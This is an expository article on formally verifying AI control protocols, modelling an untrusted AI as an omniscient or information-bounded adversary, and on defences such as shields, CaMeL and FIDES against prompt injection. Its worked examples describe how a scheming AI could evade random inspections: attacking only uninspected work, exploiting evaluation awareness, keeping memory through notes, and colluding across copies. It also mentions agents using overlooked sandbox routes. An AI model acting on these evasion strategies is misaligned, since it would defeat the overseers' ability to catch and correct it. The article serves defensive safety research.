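# Omniscient and Information-Bounded Adversaries in AI Safety Verification

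## Proving a system safe when one part of it is not trusted

Formal verification is the use of mathematical argument or exhaustive computation to prove that a system meets a stated requirement. A proof covers everything that a mathematical model of the system allows, whereas testing covers only some of the things the system might do. The method developed through work on hardware, communication protocols and concurrent programs, whose parts are complicated but have known designs.

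Unlike the ordinary parts of a system, a capable AI has no written design for its behaviour, and its developers may not be able to rule out that it is working against them. A safety proof therefore cannot assume that the AI behaves well. The developers can, however, describe the AI's permissions, the checks on its work, and the random choice of what to inspect. These trusted parts make up the defence, and the task is to prove that the whole system is safe by relying only on them.

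A control protocol is a way of deploying an AI, designed to stay safe even if the AI is trying to cause harm. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The term comes from safety-critical engineering. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence, takes its definition from a British defence standard, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) apply the same definition to advanced AI. A proof can serve as evidence in a safety case, but it is a proof about a model of the system, and someone had to decide what the AI in that model could know.

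### States, runs and safety properties

The basic model is a transition system, a diagram in which each point is a state, or description of the system at one moment, and each arrow is a move from one state to the next. *Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008), a standard textbook, introduces the idea with a drinks machine that has four states: pay, select, soda and beer. The machine starts in pay, and inserting a coin moves it to select. From there it can move to either soda or beer, and handing over the drink returns it to pay. A run is a path through the diagram that begins at a starting state and continues until it reaches a state with no outgoing arrow, or forever if it never reaches one. The drinks machine's runs never end, and one of them begins pay, select, soda, pay, select, beer. Labels on the states record whatever facts the requirement mentions, such as that the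 customer has paid.

The same picture fits software agents built on large language models (LLMs), in which the LLM selects and orders actions such as calls to outside tools. As *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes this work, a state holds the task's progress, the agent's memory and its history of tool calls. A move is an action by the agent, and the labels mark facts such as whether a user has logged in or whether personal data have leaked.

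A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Formally, every run that violates it begins with a finite sequence, called a bad prefix, that no continuation can repair. The simplest safety properties are conditions that every reachable state must satisfy. A computer can check such a condition by visiting each reachable state once, and if it finds a bad state, it can return the path that led there as a counterexample. Other safety properties concern the order of events. In Baier and Katoen's example, a cash machine must pay out only after the customer has entered a correct PIN. Detecting a violation requires knowing what happened earlier, because the moment of paying out may look the same in a good run and a bad one.

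The requirement that work eventually gets done is not a safety property, because no finite period of idleness rules out later progress. A defence that rejects everything the AI produces is therefore safe in the formal sense but useless, so readers of a safety proof have to check separately what the system still accomplishes.

### Open choices and random steps

In the state select, the drinks machine can move to soda or to beer, and the diagram assigns no probability to either. A choice left open in this way is called nondeterminism. Modellers use it when they do not know in which order two parallel programs will act, or when they have not settled a detail of the design. They also often use it when something outside their control makes the choice, as the customer does here by picking the drink.

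Unlike a customer's choice, a random step has known probabilities. If the machine flipped a fair coin and dispensed soda on heads, the modeller would know that soda has probability 1/2 and could calculate the chance of three sodas in a row. When a customer chooses, 1/2 is no better justified than any other number. The customer may always want beer, or may want beer only on days when the soda has run out. A proof that assumes even odds because the real odds are unknown can go badly wrong.

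An LLM's output usually involves random sampling, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. For this reason, Dantas and colleagues recommend probabilistic claims, such as that an agent breaks a policy with probability less than some small number ε. ProbGuard, one system in their survey, estimates these probabilities from recorded runs. This is reasonable for an agent that makes honest mistakes, but it is a weak basis for a safety claim when the AI may be an opponent. Frequencies from past runs carry over only if the AI keeps behaving as it did, and an AI that is trying to cause harm may have good reason to change.

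The cautious approach is to let the AI take any action and assign probabilities only to the randomness that the defence itself produces. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, proposes this approach for checking "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. Metere leaves the LLM's weights and sampling out of the model and treats the LLM as an adversarial oracle that may request anything. The proof instead assumes that the surrounding software can intercept every tool call before it takes effect. Computer security has long made the same distinction. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, call it natural to represent an attacker's possible actions by nondeterminism and the system's own randomisation by probability.

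### Markov decision processes and strategies

The standard model that combines choice and chance is the Markov decision process, or MDP. In each state a player chooses one of the available actions, and the next state is then random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. P(s, α, t) is the probability that action α, taken in state s, leads to state t. For each state s and each action α available there, these probabilities add up to 1 over all states t. If every state has only one available action, the MDP is a Markov chain, a purely random process.

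Baier and Katoen illustrate the mixture with two coins, one fair and one that lands heads with probability 1/6. The player chooses which coin to toss, and the model doesn't specify how, so we can say only that the probability of heads is at least 1/6 and at most 1/2. Over three tosses, the probability of at least one head is 1 − (5/6)³, about 0.42, if the player always tosses the biased coin, and 1 − (1/2)³, or 0.875, if the player always tosses the fair one. Using both coins gives a value in between.

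To get a single probability, one has to fix a strategy, which is a rule that gives the player's next move for each history of play. Writers on probabilistic verification also call it a scheduler or a policy, and sometimes an adversary. Fixing a strategy leaves the player no choices, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain and every event of interest has a definite probability. *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses a slightly more general definition, in which a strategy may assign probabilities to the possible actions after each history instead of choosing a single action.

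The phrase "for each history of play" implies that the player in an MDP sees the full state and remembers all the earlier ones. If the state includes a secret number, the player's strategy can depend on it. This matters a great deal for an AI facing a random inspection, though it hardly matters for a customer at a drinks machine.

### Sure and probabilistic guarantees

Safety claims about such models come in two kinds. A sure guarantee is a claim that no possible run of the system is harmful, so a single harmful run refutes it, however improbable. A probabilistic guarantee is a claim that the probability of harm is at most p, the highest probability the operators will tolerate, whatever strategy the adversary uses. If H(σ) is the probability of harm when the adversary follows strategy σ, the claim is that H(σ) ≤ p for every σ, or equivalently that the maximum of H(σ) over all strategies is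 at most p.

The claim concerns the maximum because an average over strategies would require odds on what the AI is going to attempt, and nobody has those. For a finite MDP a computer can find the maximum by giving each state s a value x(s), the highest probability of harm from that state onwards. Harmful states have value 1, and states from which harm is out of reach have value 0. For every other state,

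x(s) = max over α of Σₜ P(s, α, t) · x(t).

The value of an action is the average value of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities, and the value of a state is the value of the worst action available there. The calculation also yields an attack, meaning a strategy that attains the maximum. Kwiatkowska and colleagues cite an early use in security, where analysts used the software to generate the best sequences of commands for working out a PIN through a programming interface.

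One system can have both kinds of guarantee. In an example from Baier and Katoen, two programs share a resource, and an arbiter settles simultaneous requests by tossing a fair coin. On every run, the two programs never use the resource at the same time. A waiting program gets its turn within nine steps with probability at least 7/8, whatever order the programs act in. This second guarantee is a lower bound on the probability of a good event, whereas a safety claim gives an upper bound on the probability of a bad one, but both bounds hold for all strategies.

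The two kinds of guarantee coincide when the probability of violating a safety property is zero under every strategy. In that case no run violates the property, because a violation would show up in some finite stretch of a run, and at least one strategy gives that stretch a probability above zero. When some strategy has a nonzero probability of causing a violation, the two guarantees differ, and many sensible defences, including any that work by spot checks, can support only the probabilistic kind.

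### Ten batches, nine inspections

An AI delivers ten batches of work and may spoil at most one of them. Before the first delivery, the defence chooses one batch uniformly at random to leave uninspected, and it inspects the other nine. Inspection always detects a spoiled batch, so a spoiled batch does damage only if it is the uninspected one.

A run is determined by which number the defence drew and which batch, if any, the AI spoiled. There are ten possibilities for the draw and eleven for the AI, which gives 110 runs. In ten of these, the AI spoils the batch that nobody inspects and causes harm, so the defence cannot guarantee safety with certainty. The probability of harm is not simply 10 divided by 110, because only the draw has known odds. A safety case should report the probability of harm under the AI's best strategy, which requires first specifying which strategies the AI has.

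That depends on what the AI knows about the draw. It might be able to read the file that contains the number or, without access to the file, predict the random number generator's output. It might hear from another copy of itself that has seen the inspection schedule, or remember earlier rounds in which the supposedly random draw followed a pattern. Or it might know only that the defence will skip one batch in ten. The rules of the example allow all of these.

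*Model Checking Concurrent Programs with Nondeterminism and Randomization* (Chadha, Sistla and Viswanathan, 2010) gives a small example, taken from earlier work, in which the result depends on what a strategy can observe. One program, Toss, tosses a fair coin, and another, Guess, guesses the outcome without communicating with Toss. A correct guess should have probability at most 1/2. But the usual analysis allows strategies that depend on the entire state, including the coin, so one of them matches the guess to the coin and the maximum probability is 1. Chadha and colleagues consider such strategies unreasonable for programs of this kind, and they restrict each program's choices to depend only on what that program can observe. The restriction is plainly right for Guess because the example stipulates that no information passes between the programs. With an untrusted AI, someone has to establish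 that no information leaks in the actual deployment.

An analyst who wants to prove the ten-batch defence safe can therefore model the AI in two ways. The first, which is the ordinary reading of an MDP, treats the AI as an omniscient adversary that can make any available move at any time, with full knowledge of the system's state and past. This model does not rely on the AI being ignorant of anything, but it can lead the analyst to reject a defence that would have worked. The second treats the AI as a bounded adversary, whose choices can depend only on what the analyst assumes it observes and remembers, but whose computing power is unlimited. The corresponding formal model is the partially observable MDP, or POMDP. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker review POMDPs in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) as a model of agents with limited power to observe their surroundings, and they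 note elsewhere that POMDPs suit security protocols with secret keys. A bounded adversary has fewer strategies, so the worst case either stays the same or improves for the defender, and the improved figure holds as long as the AI is as ignorant as the analyst assumed.

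## The omniscient adversary: the untrusted AI may do anything

The omniscient model starts from a transition system in which each state belongs to the side, AI or defence, that picks the next move there. The AI may take any available move in its own states. The modeller marks some states as harmful. A sure guarantee means that no run from the starting state enters a harmful state.

Some security researchers want designers of AI agents to assume routinely that the model may do anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google and several universities and companies, treats the AI model as an untrusted component and assumes nothing about how it behaves. It compares this approach to the design of an operating system, whose core has to cope with any sequence of requests from a hostile program. A security argument made this way should still hold when the developers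 replace one AI model with another.

### What the model grants the AI

Requiring that no run be harmful implicitly treats the AI as omniscient, although nobody writes that assumption into such a model. In the ten-batch example, an AI that read the inspection schedule and an AI that made a lucky guess produce the same harmful run, so a claim about all runs has to rule out both.

The adversary gains perfect memory in the same way. In some run, the AI acts on a detail it saw a thousand steps earlier, even if the real system wipes its memory between tasks. If two copies of the AI work on separate machines, then in some run both act at exactly the moment when their combined actions do damage, so they coordinate perfectly without exchanging a message.

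The model also sets no limit on the AI's computing power. If the AI may type any password, it types the right one in some run, however long the password is. To count the password as a safeguard, an analyst has to exclude the correct guess from the AI's allowed moves, which means assuming the AI can't work it out.

### A proof on five states

Suppose an AI writes programs one after another, and the defence reviews each one and decides where it runs. The defence can send a program to a sandbox, an isolated machine, or queue it for the live system. Queued programs install automatically, and nobody can recall them. A program in the sandbox can keep running or finish, and when it finishes, the AI's next program comes up for review. A program on the live system can finish in the same way, or it can do damage.

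| State | Who moves | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| review (start) | defence | sandbox, queue |
| sandbox | AI | sandbox, review |
| queue | defence | live |
| live | AI | review, harm |
| harm | nobody | harm |

Suppose the defence sends every program to the sandbox. To prove this safe, we look for an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that contains the starting state, contains no harmful state, and has no permitted move leading out of it. The set of all states except harm does not qualify, because it contains the state live, which has a move to harm. The system may still be safe, since a run may never reach live, but proving it requires a smaller set.

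The smaller set {review, sandbox} works. It contains the start and excludes harm. From review, the rule permits only the move to sandbox, and from sandbox the AI can only stay or return to review. By induction on the number of steps, every run stays in the set. Each check concerns a single move, so the proof doesn't depend on what the AI is planning or how long it has been planning. Real systems have too many states to list, so engineers write the invariant as a condition, such as "no unreviewed program holds a live password", and check that every type of move preserves it.

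The hard part is usually finding the invariant. For a finite system a computer can find one by working backwards from harm, and it can do so before anyone has settled the defence's rule. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) sets out the standard construction. Let A₀ be the set of harmful states, and let

Aᵢ₊₁ = Aᵢ ∪ {AI states with at least one move into Aᵢ} ∪ {defence states whose every move leads into Aᵢ}.

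Then Aᵢ contains exactly the states from which the AI can force harm within i steps. In the example, A₀ is {harm}. A₁ adds live, because the AI can move from there to harm. A₂ adds queue, whose only move leads to live. Review stays out because the defence can choose sandbox, and sandbox stays out because neither of its moves leads into A₂. The next round adds nothing, so the computation stops.

The remaining states, review and sandbox, are those from which the defence can keep the system safe forever. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) calls a set closed if one player cannot leave it, so that the other can keep the play inside it, and states that the backward computation takes time proportional to the number of arrows in the diagram. The defence's rule, which also comes from this computation, is to move from a safe state only to another safe state, which here means never using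 the queue.

The result also holds for every weaker adversary. Let R be the set of all runs and R(σ) the set of runs possible when the AI follows strategy σ. A strategy can only select among the available moves, so R(σ) is a subset of R, and if R contains no harmful run, neither does R(σ). This is true whether the AI is forgetful, random, short of computing time, controlled by an outsider or sincerely helpful. Retraining the AI leaves the proof intact as long as the list of moves stays the same. Taking away permissions can't break the proof either, since that only removes runs.

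A harmful run in the model does not prove that the real AI is unsafe, because the run may depend on knowledge the real AI lacks. When the defence relies on random choices, the omniscient model can greatly overestimate the risk.

### Fallback controllers and shields

Control engineers used this model before LLM agents existed. In the Simplex architecture, a complicated controller without a safety proof normally steers the machine, a simple controller serves as a fallback, and a monitor switches between them. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces the idea to the problem of trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems, and applies it to deep learning. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists a human pilot as one possible untrusted component, and describes Auto GCAS, an aircraft system for avoiding collisions with the ground, whose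 fallback is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

The classic safety proof covers the monitor and the fallback and assumes nothing about the complicated controller. The monitor has to step in while the fallback can still avoid harm, so it must guard the boundary of the closed set rather than the boundary of harm. In the five-state example, a monitor that waited until a program was in the queue would act too late. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this arrangement as a separation of capability from authority, in which the learned controller proposes actions and the monitor determines whether it may carry them out.

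A cautious fallback can waste much of the better controller's performance. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design, the fallback stays in control forever once it has taken over. Their version can switch back, and it retrains the neural controller in the meantime. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) went further by using run-time checks instead of requiring the fallback to be verified in advance. Their safety proof does not depend on how either controller works internally. In one case study, neural networks steered groups of F-16 aircraft and occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

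A shield applies the same idea to single actions. Shields were developed for reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and so will eventually try almost anything. The method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) builds a game from the safety requirement and a simplified model of the environment, and computes the states from which the system can always stay safe. The shield stops any action that would leave those states and otherwise interferes as little as possible. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) includes the general result that every run of every strategy in a shielded system is safe, which covers the learner during and after training.

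Current tools also build shields that tolerate a little risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents one that computes the risk of every action in every state and compares it with a threshold. In a grid world where the learner could slip into lava, it had only a few accidents during training with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. An unshielded learner reached a reasonable score but kept having accidents throughout training, so its score alone was a poor measure of its safety.

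### Agents whose language model may output anything

For LLM agents, the usual threat is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the LLM follows them. Training the LLM to ignore such instructions makes the attack less likely to work but doesn't guarantee that it will fail. CaMeL (2025), a design from Google DeepMind, limits what injected instructions can do even if an LLM follows them.

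*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. A privileged LLM receives the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined LLM reads the untrusted material, but it has no tools and can only return values, such as a client's name. An interpreter runs the plan, records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks a policy before every tool call. The quarantined LLM can return any value, and its answers may change which branch of the plan runs, but they cannot add a step to the plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity.

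The privileged LLM has much more power because it writes the plan. If that LLM is working against its developers, the only protections are the policy checks and whatever anyone can establish about the plan in advance. Nikolaou and colleagues add software that turns the plan into a finite transition system and tests it before any tool runs. For instance, it can test the plan against the rule that nobody may disconnect a computer from the network without the incident-response team's approval. The software treats each loop as an open choice between repeating and exiting. This covers every possible number of repetitions, but they accept that it may also block some safe plans.

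The labels on CaMeL's values come from information-flow control, an older branch of computer security that tracks where data came from and restricts where they may go. For example, if Ann, Bob and Carl may read one document, and Bob, Carl and Dee may read another, then only Bob and Carl may read a text derived from both. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent built on this principle at Microsoft. Since nobody can tell which parts of its input an LLM has used, FIDES labels the output as though the LLM had used all of it. The agent may then take a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if the decision rests on trusted data, and it may send information only to people allowed to read it.

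These checks work on labels, so the policy holds whatever the LLM outputs. A hostile LLM could still do any damage that the policy permits. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) comes closest to a full treatment of that case. It presents a small programming language for agents and gives a computer-checked proof that secrets do not influence public outputs in any program written in the language, including programs that the LLM writes at run time. The paper concludes that even a fully compromised LLM must follow the policy, provided the tools check labels correctly and the plan never uses "endorse", a command that relabels untrusted data as trusted.

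### The cost in completed tasks

A defence that must hold for every possible output will refuse some legitimate work. Several groups have measured this loss on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with a set of prompt-injection attacks. Costa and colleagues used it to test an ordinary agent and FIDES, both with the LLM GPT-4o. The figures are the percentages of tasks completed without an attack.

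| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks on | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Without checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent, and with checks none did. FIDES completes some of the tasks that the checks would otherwise block. It keeps untrusted values in variables that the planning LLM doesn't see, so reading an email no longer taints everything the agent does next. The travel tasks are the exception, because the policy lets many travel tools run on untrusted data, so the checks didn't reduce how many tasks the ordinary agent completed, and because GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

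CaMeL's policy checks still reduce task completion with newer models. Garby and colleagues found that, with the checks off, CaMeL completed 66.7% of attempts at the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and 70.8% with MiMo-v2.5, another recent model. With the checks on, both figures fell to 37.5%. Their own agent, whose checks are always on, reached 75% and 64.6% with the same two models. There were only 16 banking tasks, each tried three times, so the margins of error are around 20 points or more and small differences could be due to chance.

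Garby and colleagues' agent does so well partly because its plans may use the "endorse" command. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, both on a task where the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file. When they removed the command, that attack failed, but so did honest tasks of the same kind, and the completion rate with MiMo-v2.5 dropped from 64.6% to 54.2%. Labels record where a payment request came from, not whether it is genuine, so a policy based on them has to accept both the real invoice and the forged one or refuse both.

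Peters-Gill and colleagues measured a different part of the performance loss. They ran CaMeL with no policies, so their figures cover only the loss from fixing the agent's plan before it has seen any data. On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark for managing industrial equipment, completion fell from 87.5% to 82.1% with GPT-5.5, from 88.4% to 67.0% with Claude Fable 5, and from 64.3% to 20.5% with the much weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Most failures came from committing to a plan too early, for example when a tool's output showed that the task needed a step missing from the plan. Stronger models tended to lose less, though Fable 5 lost more than the older GPT-4.1, which fell from 81.2% to 64.3%. A safety case that relies on such a design should therefore include measurements of the loss with the model and policies that the operators will use.

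### Moves that the modeller left out

"The AI may do anything" means the AI may take any move in the diagram. Suppose the sandbox in the five-state example shares a disk with the live system, and a program in the sandbox can use the disk to reach the live system. The diagram should then have an arrow from sandbox to live. With that arrow, A₂ contains sandbox as well as queue, since the AI can now move from sandbox into A₁. In the next round, both of the defence's moves from review lead into A₂, so A₃ contains every state, and the AI can force harm from the start. The earlier proof is correct, but only for a system without the shared disk.

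For this reason, the guarantees in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* depend on complete mediation, which means that every request from the AI passes through a checkpoint the AI cannot avoid. This is harder to arrange for agents than for ordinary programs. A phone app requests permissions from a fixed list, whereas an agent combines tools as it goes and visits arbitrary web addresses. AI agents have already used routes that the designers of their sandboxes overlooked.

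Other designs have similar gaps in what their models cover. The proof for FIDES leaves out what an observer could learn from the timing or size of network messages. The 2017 shields count any situation that contradicts their model of the environment as a win for the system, because a shield can only be expected to work where its model is right. Combining systems can also create gaps. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that several agents, each protected by CaMeL, can be unsafe together, because material that one agent handled as untrusted data may reach another as an instruction.

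### Secrets and the refinement paradox

Adding moves to a model can only make a safety property harder to prove, so a modeller who is unsure whether the AI can do something should include it. For a secrecy property, though, including a move the AI can't make can produce a false proof.

*Whither Programs as Specifications* (2019) gives a very small example of a program with a secret bit, hi, and a public bit, lo. The program leaves hi unchanged and sets lo to 0 or 1, and the model leaves open which. Each bit can start at either value and lo can end at either value, so there are eight possible runs. Lo can end at 0 or 1 whatever the value of hi, so an observer who sees lo's final value can't rule out either value of hi. By this test, known as possibilistic noninterference, the program doesn't leak hi.

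If we delete the four runs in which lo ends up different from hi, lo ends up equal to hi in the remaining four, so anyone who reads the public bit learns the secret. The original model allowed all four of these runs. An untrusted AI that sets lo can therefore copy the secret, even though an analyst who modelled the AI as free to choose either value will have certified the system as secure.

A program refines a model if every run of the program is also a run of the model. Any actual AI refines the model in which the AI may do anything. Refinement preserves safety properties because they forbid particular runs, and refinement adds none. The secrecy test instead requires certain runs to exist. For each run and each other value of the secret, some run with that other value must look the same from outside, and refinement can remove it. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) credits Jacob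 with showing in 1989 that refinement need not preserve security of this kind, and *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) discusses the problem under its common name, the refinement paradox.

One remedy, which Roscoe proposed in the 1990s, is to require the public side of the system to behave deterministically, so that an implementation has no open choice to exploit. Another is to replace the open choice with a random one. If a fair coin sets lo, then a program that copies hi into lo no longer counts as a refinement, as *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* (2012) demonstrates on a similar fragment. This works when the defence tosses the coin, but not when the AI makes the choice, since nobody can assume that the AI chooses at random.

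For an untrusted AI, the secrecy claim must hold for each strategy separately, meaning that changing the secret while the strategy stays fixed must not change what the public sees. The strategy "copy hi into lo" fails this test, so the analysis correctly reports a leak. An omniscient adversary can always read hi, and if it controls any public output, it can always follow that strategy, so no such system could pass. To prove that an AI with a public output keeps a secret, the analyst has to assume, or the defence has to enforce, some limit on what the AI's choices can depend on. The interpreter for Garby and colleagues' language enforces this limit by labelling everything that a secret has influenced, so that the tools can block it from being made public.

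## The bounded adversary: ignorance, memory and isolation as limits on strategy

A bounded adversary has the same moves as an omniscient one but fewer ways of choosing among them. In the ten-batch example, it can still spoil any batch, including the uninspected one. But it cannot follow the rule "spoil the uninspected batch", because it doesn't know which batch that is. The analyst models an information limit by removing strategies that depend on facts the adversary doesn't have.

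### Observations and uniform strategies

The modeller starts with an observation function, obs, which maps each state to what the adversary sees there. In the ten-batch example, a state records the number the defence drew and the next batch, and obs returns only the batch: obs(draw, batch) = batch. The adversary must have the same moves available in all states with the same observation, since otherwise it could use the available moves to tell those states apart.

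Two histories are indistinguishable, written h ~ h′, if they have the same length and the same observation at every step. *Representing Strategies* (2016) uses a definition of this form. *Knowledge Sharing in Coalitions* (2015) adds that the player must have taken the same actions in both, because a player that remembers its own moves can tell histories apart by them. A strategy σ is uniform if

h ~ h′ implies σ(h) = σ(h′).

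If the adversary randomises, σ(h) is a probability distribution over moves and the condition is unchanged. *Uniform Strategies* (2012) explains the condition by saying that a player cannot follow a strategy that prescribes different moves in situations the player cannot tell apart.

Just before the AI delivers batch 4, having spoiled nothing so far, there are ten possible histories, one for each number the defence may have drawn. The AI cannot tell them apart, so a uniform strategy does the same thing in all ten. Without randomising, the AI can therefore only choose in advance one batch to spoil, or none, and the probability of harm is at most 1/10. Randomising over batch numbers averages these strategies, so it cannot beat 1/10 either. The omniscient adversary can cause harm with probability 1. It is the special case in which no two histories look alike, and as *Towards the Verification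 of Strategic Properties in Multi-Agent Systems with Imperfect Information* (2021) points out, every strategy is then uniform.

A small change to obs can let the AI avoid getting caught without changing its greatest probability of harm. If the AI learns after each delivery whether the defence inspected that batch, the greatest probability of harm is still 1/10, because the AI must still commit to a batch before learning whether the defence will inspect it. But the AI can now wait to see whether the defence inspects the first nine batches. If it does, the tenth must be the uninspected one, and the AI spoils it; otherwise the AI delivers honest work throughout. This AI does harm one time in ten and is never caught, whereas an AI that learns nothing about past inspections and spoils a batch is caught nine times in ten. A safety case that counts on eventually catching the AI therefore has to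 specify what the AI learns about past inspections.

Requiring indistinguishable histories to have the same length also means that the adversary always knows how many steps have passed. To model an AI that can't tell how long it has been running, the analyst needs a looser relation under which histories of different lengths can be indistinguishable.

### Encoding ignorance and memory

Suppose each task given to an AI is secretly a test with probability 0.2, and an attack during a test gets the AI shut down. If the AI cannot tell tests from deployment, the two kinds of state share an observation, so a uniform strategy must attack with the same probability in both. Each attack then hits a real task with probability 0.8. If serious damage takes ten attacks, all ten must hit real tasks, which has probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. An AI with evaluation awareness can tell when it is being tested,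 so tests and real tasks belong to separate observation classes. It can therefore limit its attacks to real tasks, and given enough of them it succeeds with probability 1.

The assumption concerns whole histories, so making the current prompts identical is not enough. If the AI remembers an earlier message that revealed the test, it can tell the two situations apart.

A stateless AI remembers nothing, so its choice depends only on its current input. *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (2023) calls such rules uniform memoryless strategies, defined as functions of the current state with σ(q) = σ(q′) whenever q and q′ look the same. Suppose an AI sees a random digit in the morning and can do damage in the afternoon by entering that digit. An AI with recall always succeeds, but a stateless AI gets the same afternoon input whatever the digit was, so it succeeds with probability 1/10.

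The AI could also be given a file for notes, which the software includes in its next input. The file is part of the state and, because the AI reads it, part of the observation too. The strategy still depends only on the current observation, but that observation can now include the morning's digit, so the probability of damage returns to 1. Even a file that can hold only "yes" or "no" raises the probability from 1/10 to 2/10, because the AI can enter either of two digits in the afternoon, depending on the note.

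*Information Tracking in Distributed Games* (Berwanger and Kaiser, 2010) represents finite memory as a small machine that reads each observation, updates its internal state and outputs an action. An LLM keeps nothing between calls by itself, but agent software commonly feeds the transcript back to it, so such an agent should be modelled as having recall. Anything the AI can write now and read later, such as a file name or a comment in a program, also serves as memory.

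Randomness can help a forgetful adversary. Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2007), in *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information*, note that randomised strategies are more powerful than deterministic ones when a player lacks perfect information. Suppose a stateless AI receives the same input twice, and does damage only if it waits the first time and acts the second. Acting the first time ends the run harmlessly. A deterministic AI either always waits or always acts, so it never does damage. One that acts with probability a each time succeeds with probability (1 − a) · a, which reaches a maximum of 1/4 at a = 1/2. An analyst who checked only deterministic strategies would report a risk of zero, which would be a serious mistake because LLM outputs usually involve random sampling.

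### Isolated copies and colluding copies

When several copies of an AI run at once, the modeller has to decide whether they are one player or several. Isolated copies each have their own observation function and uniform strategy, so the adversary's plan is a list of strategies, one per copy. Colluding copies act as one player with pooled observations. *Knowledge Sharing in Coalitions* models pooling by letting each member's move depend on what the whole group can distinguish, so two histories count as the same only if no member can tell them apart.

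Suppose each of two copies sees its own fair coin, and they do damage if each correctly guesses the other's. They always succeed if they pool their observations. Isolated copies can still succeed with probability 1/2 if each guesses that the other's coin matches its own, since both are then right whenever the coins match. They can't do better, because either copy alone guesses right only half the time. Multiplying their individual chances gives 1/4, which is too low because this strategy makes them right or wrong together.

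Isolation stops copies from exchanging messages, but it leaves any prior agreement in place. Suppose two copies do damage if they act in the same one of ten hours. If their choices are independent and random, the probability of damage is 1/10. In the worst case it is 1, because both can follow the rule "act in hour one". The formal definition accounts for this by taking the maximum over whole lists of strategies, one per copy, as though a single planner had chosen them all. Berwanger and Kaiser describe players in such games as aware of each other's strategies, though not of what the others observe. Even without prior contact, two copies of one model that receive the same instructions may well settle on the same rule by reasoning in the same way.

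A shared list of random numbers doesn't raise the maximum, because it only averages over plans that the copies could have followed without it. To break the agreement, the defence has to make the copies' observations differ in ways that neither can predict. For example, it could start each copy's ten-hour clock at an independent random hour. If the clocks are the copies' only evidence of the time, "hour one" is then the same real hour for both only one time in ten.

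Some channels fall between isolation and pooling because they work only some of the time. *Probably Approximately Knowing* (Zamir and Moses, 2020) gives an example in which Alice learns whether a "go" signal has come. She and Bob want to fire together if it has come and hold fire otherwise. Each message is lost with probability 0.1. If the signal comes, Alice sends two messages and then fires, and Bob fires if at least one message reaches him. When Alice fires, Bob fires too with probability 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. Without a channel, Bob's decision could not depend on the signal. If Alice and Bob were two copies of an AI, an analyst would do better to treat this channel as full collusion than as isolation.

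### Ordering adversaries by what they know

A game with four fair coins separates five kinds of adversary. At step one, the defence shows the AI the first coin and takes it away. At step two, it shows the AI the second coin and keeps the third, already tossed, under a cup. The AI must then guess how all four coins land before the defence tosses the fourth. The AI does damage if all four guesses are right.

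| Adversary | What its choice may depend on | Coins it knows | Greatest probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophetic | state, past and future random steps | all four | 1 |
| Fully informed (omniscient) | state and past | first, second, third | 1/2 |
| Partial observation with recall | everything it has observed | first, second | 1/4 |
| Memoryless | current observation | second | 1/8 |
| Blind | nothing | none | 1/16 |

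*Verifying nondeterministic probabilistic channel systems against ω-regular linear-time properties* uses "blind" differently from the table, for a scheduler that ignores the contents of message channels but still sees which locations the system has passed through. The blind adversary in the table sees nothing, including the time.

The probabilities fall down the table because extra knowledge never lowers the greatest harm an adversary can cause. To prove this, let ~ be one adversary's indistinguishability relation and ≈ another's. Suppose the second adversary knows at least as much, meaning that h ≈ h′ implies h ~ h′. Take any strategy σ that is uniform for the first. If h ≈ h′, then h ~ h′, and so σ(h) = σ(h′). Hence σ is uniform for the second adversary too. Write U(~) and U(≈) for the two sets of uniform strategies, and H(σ) for the probability of harm under σ. Since U(~) is a subset of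 U(≈),

max of H(σ) over U(~) ≤ max of H(σ) over U(≈).

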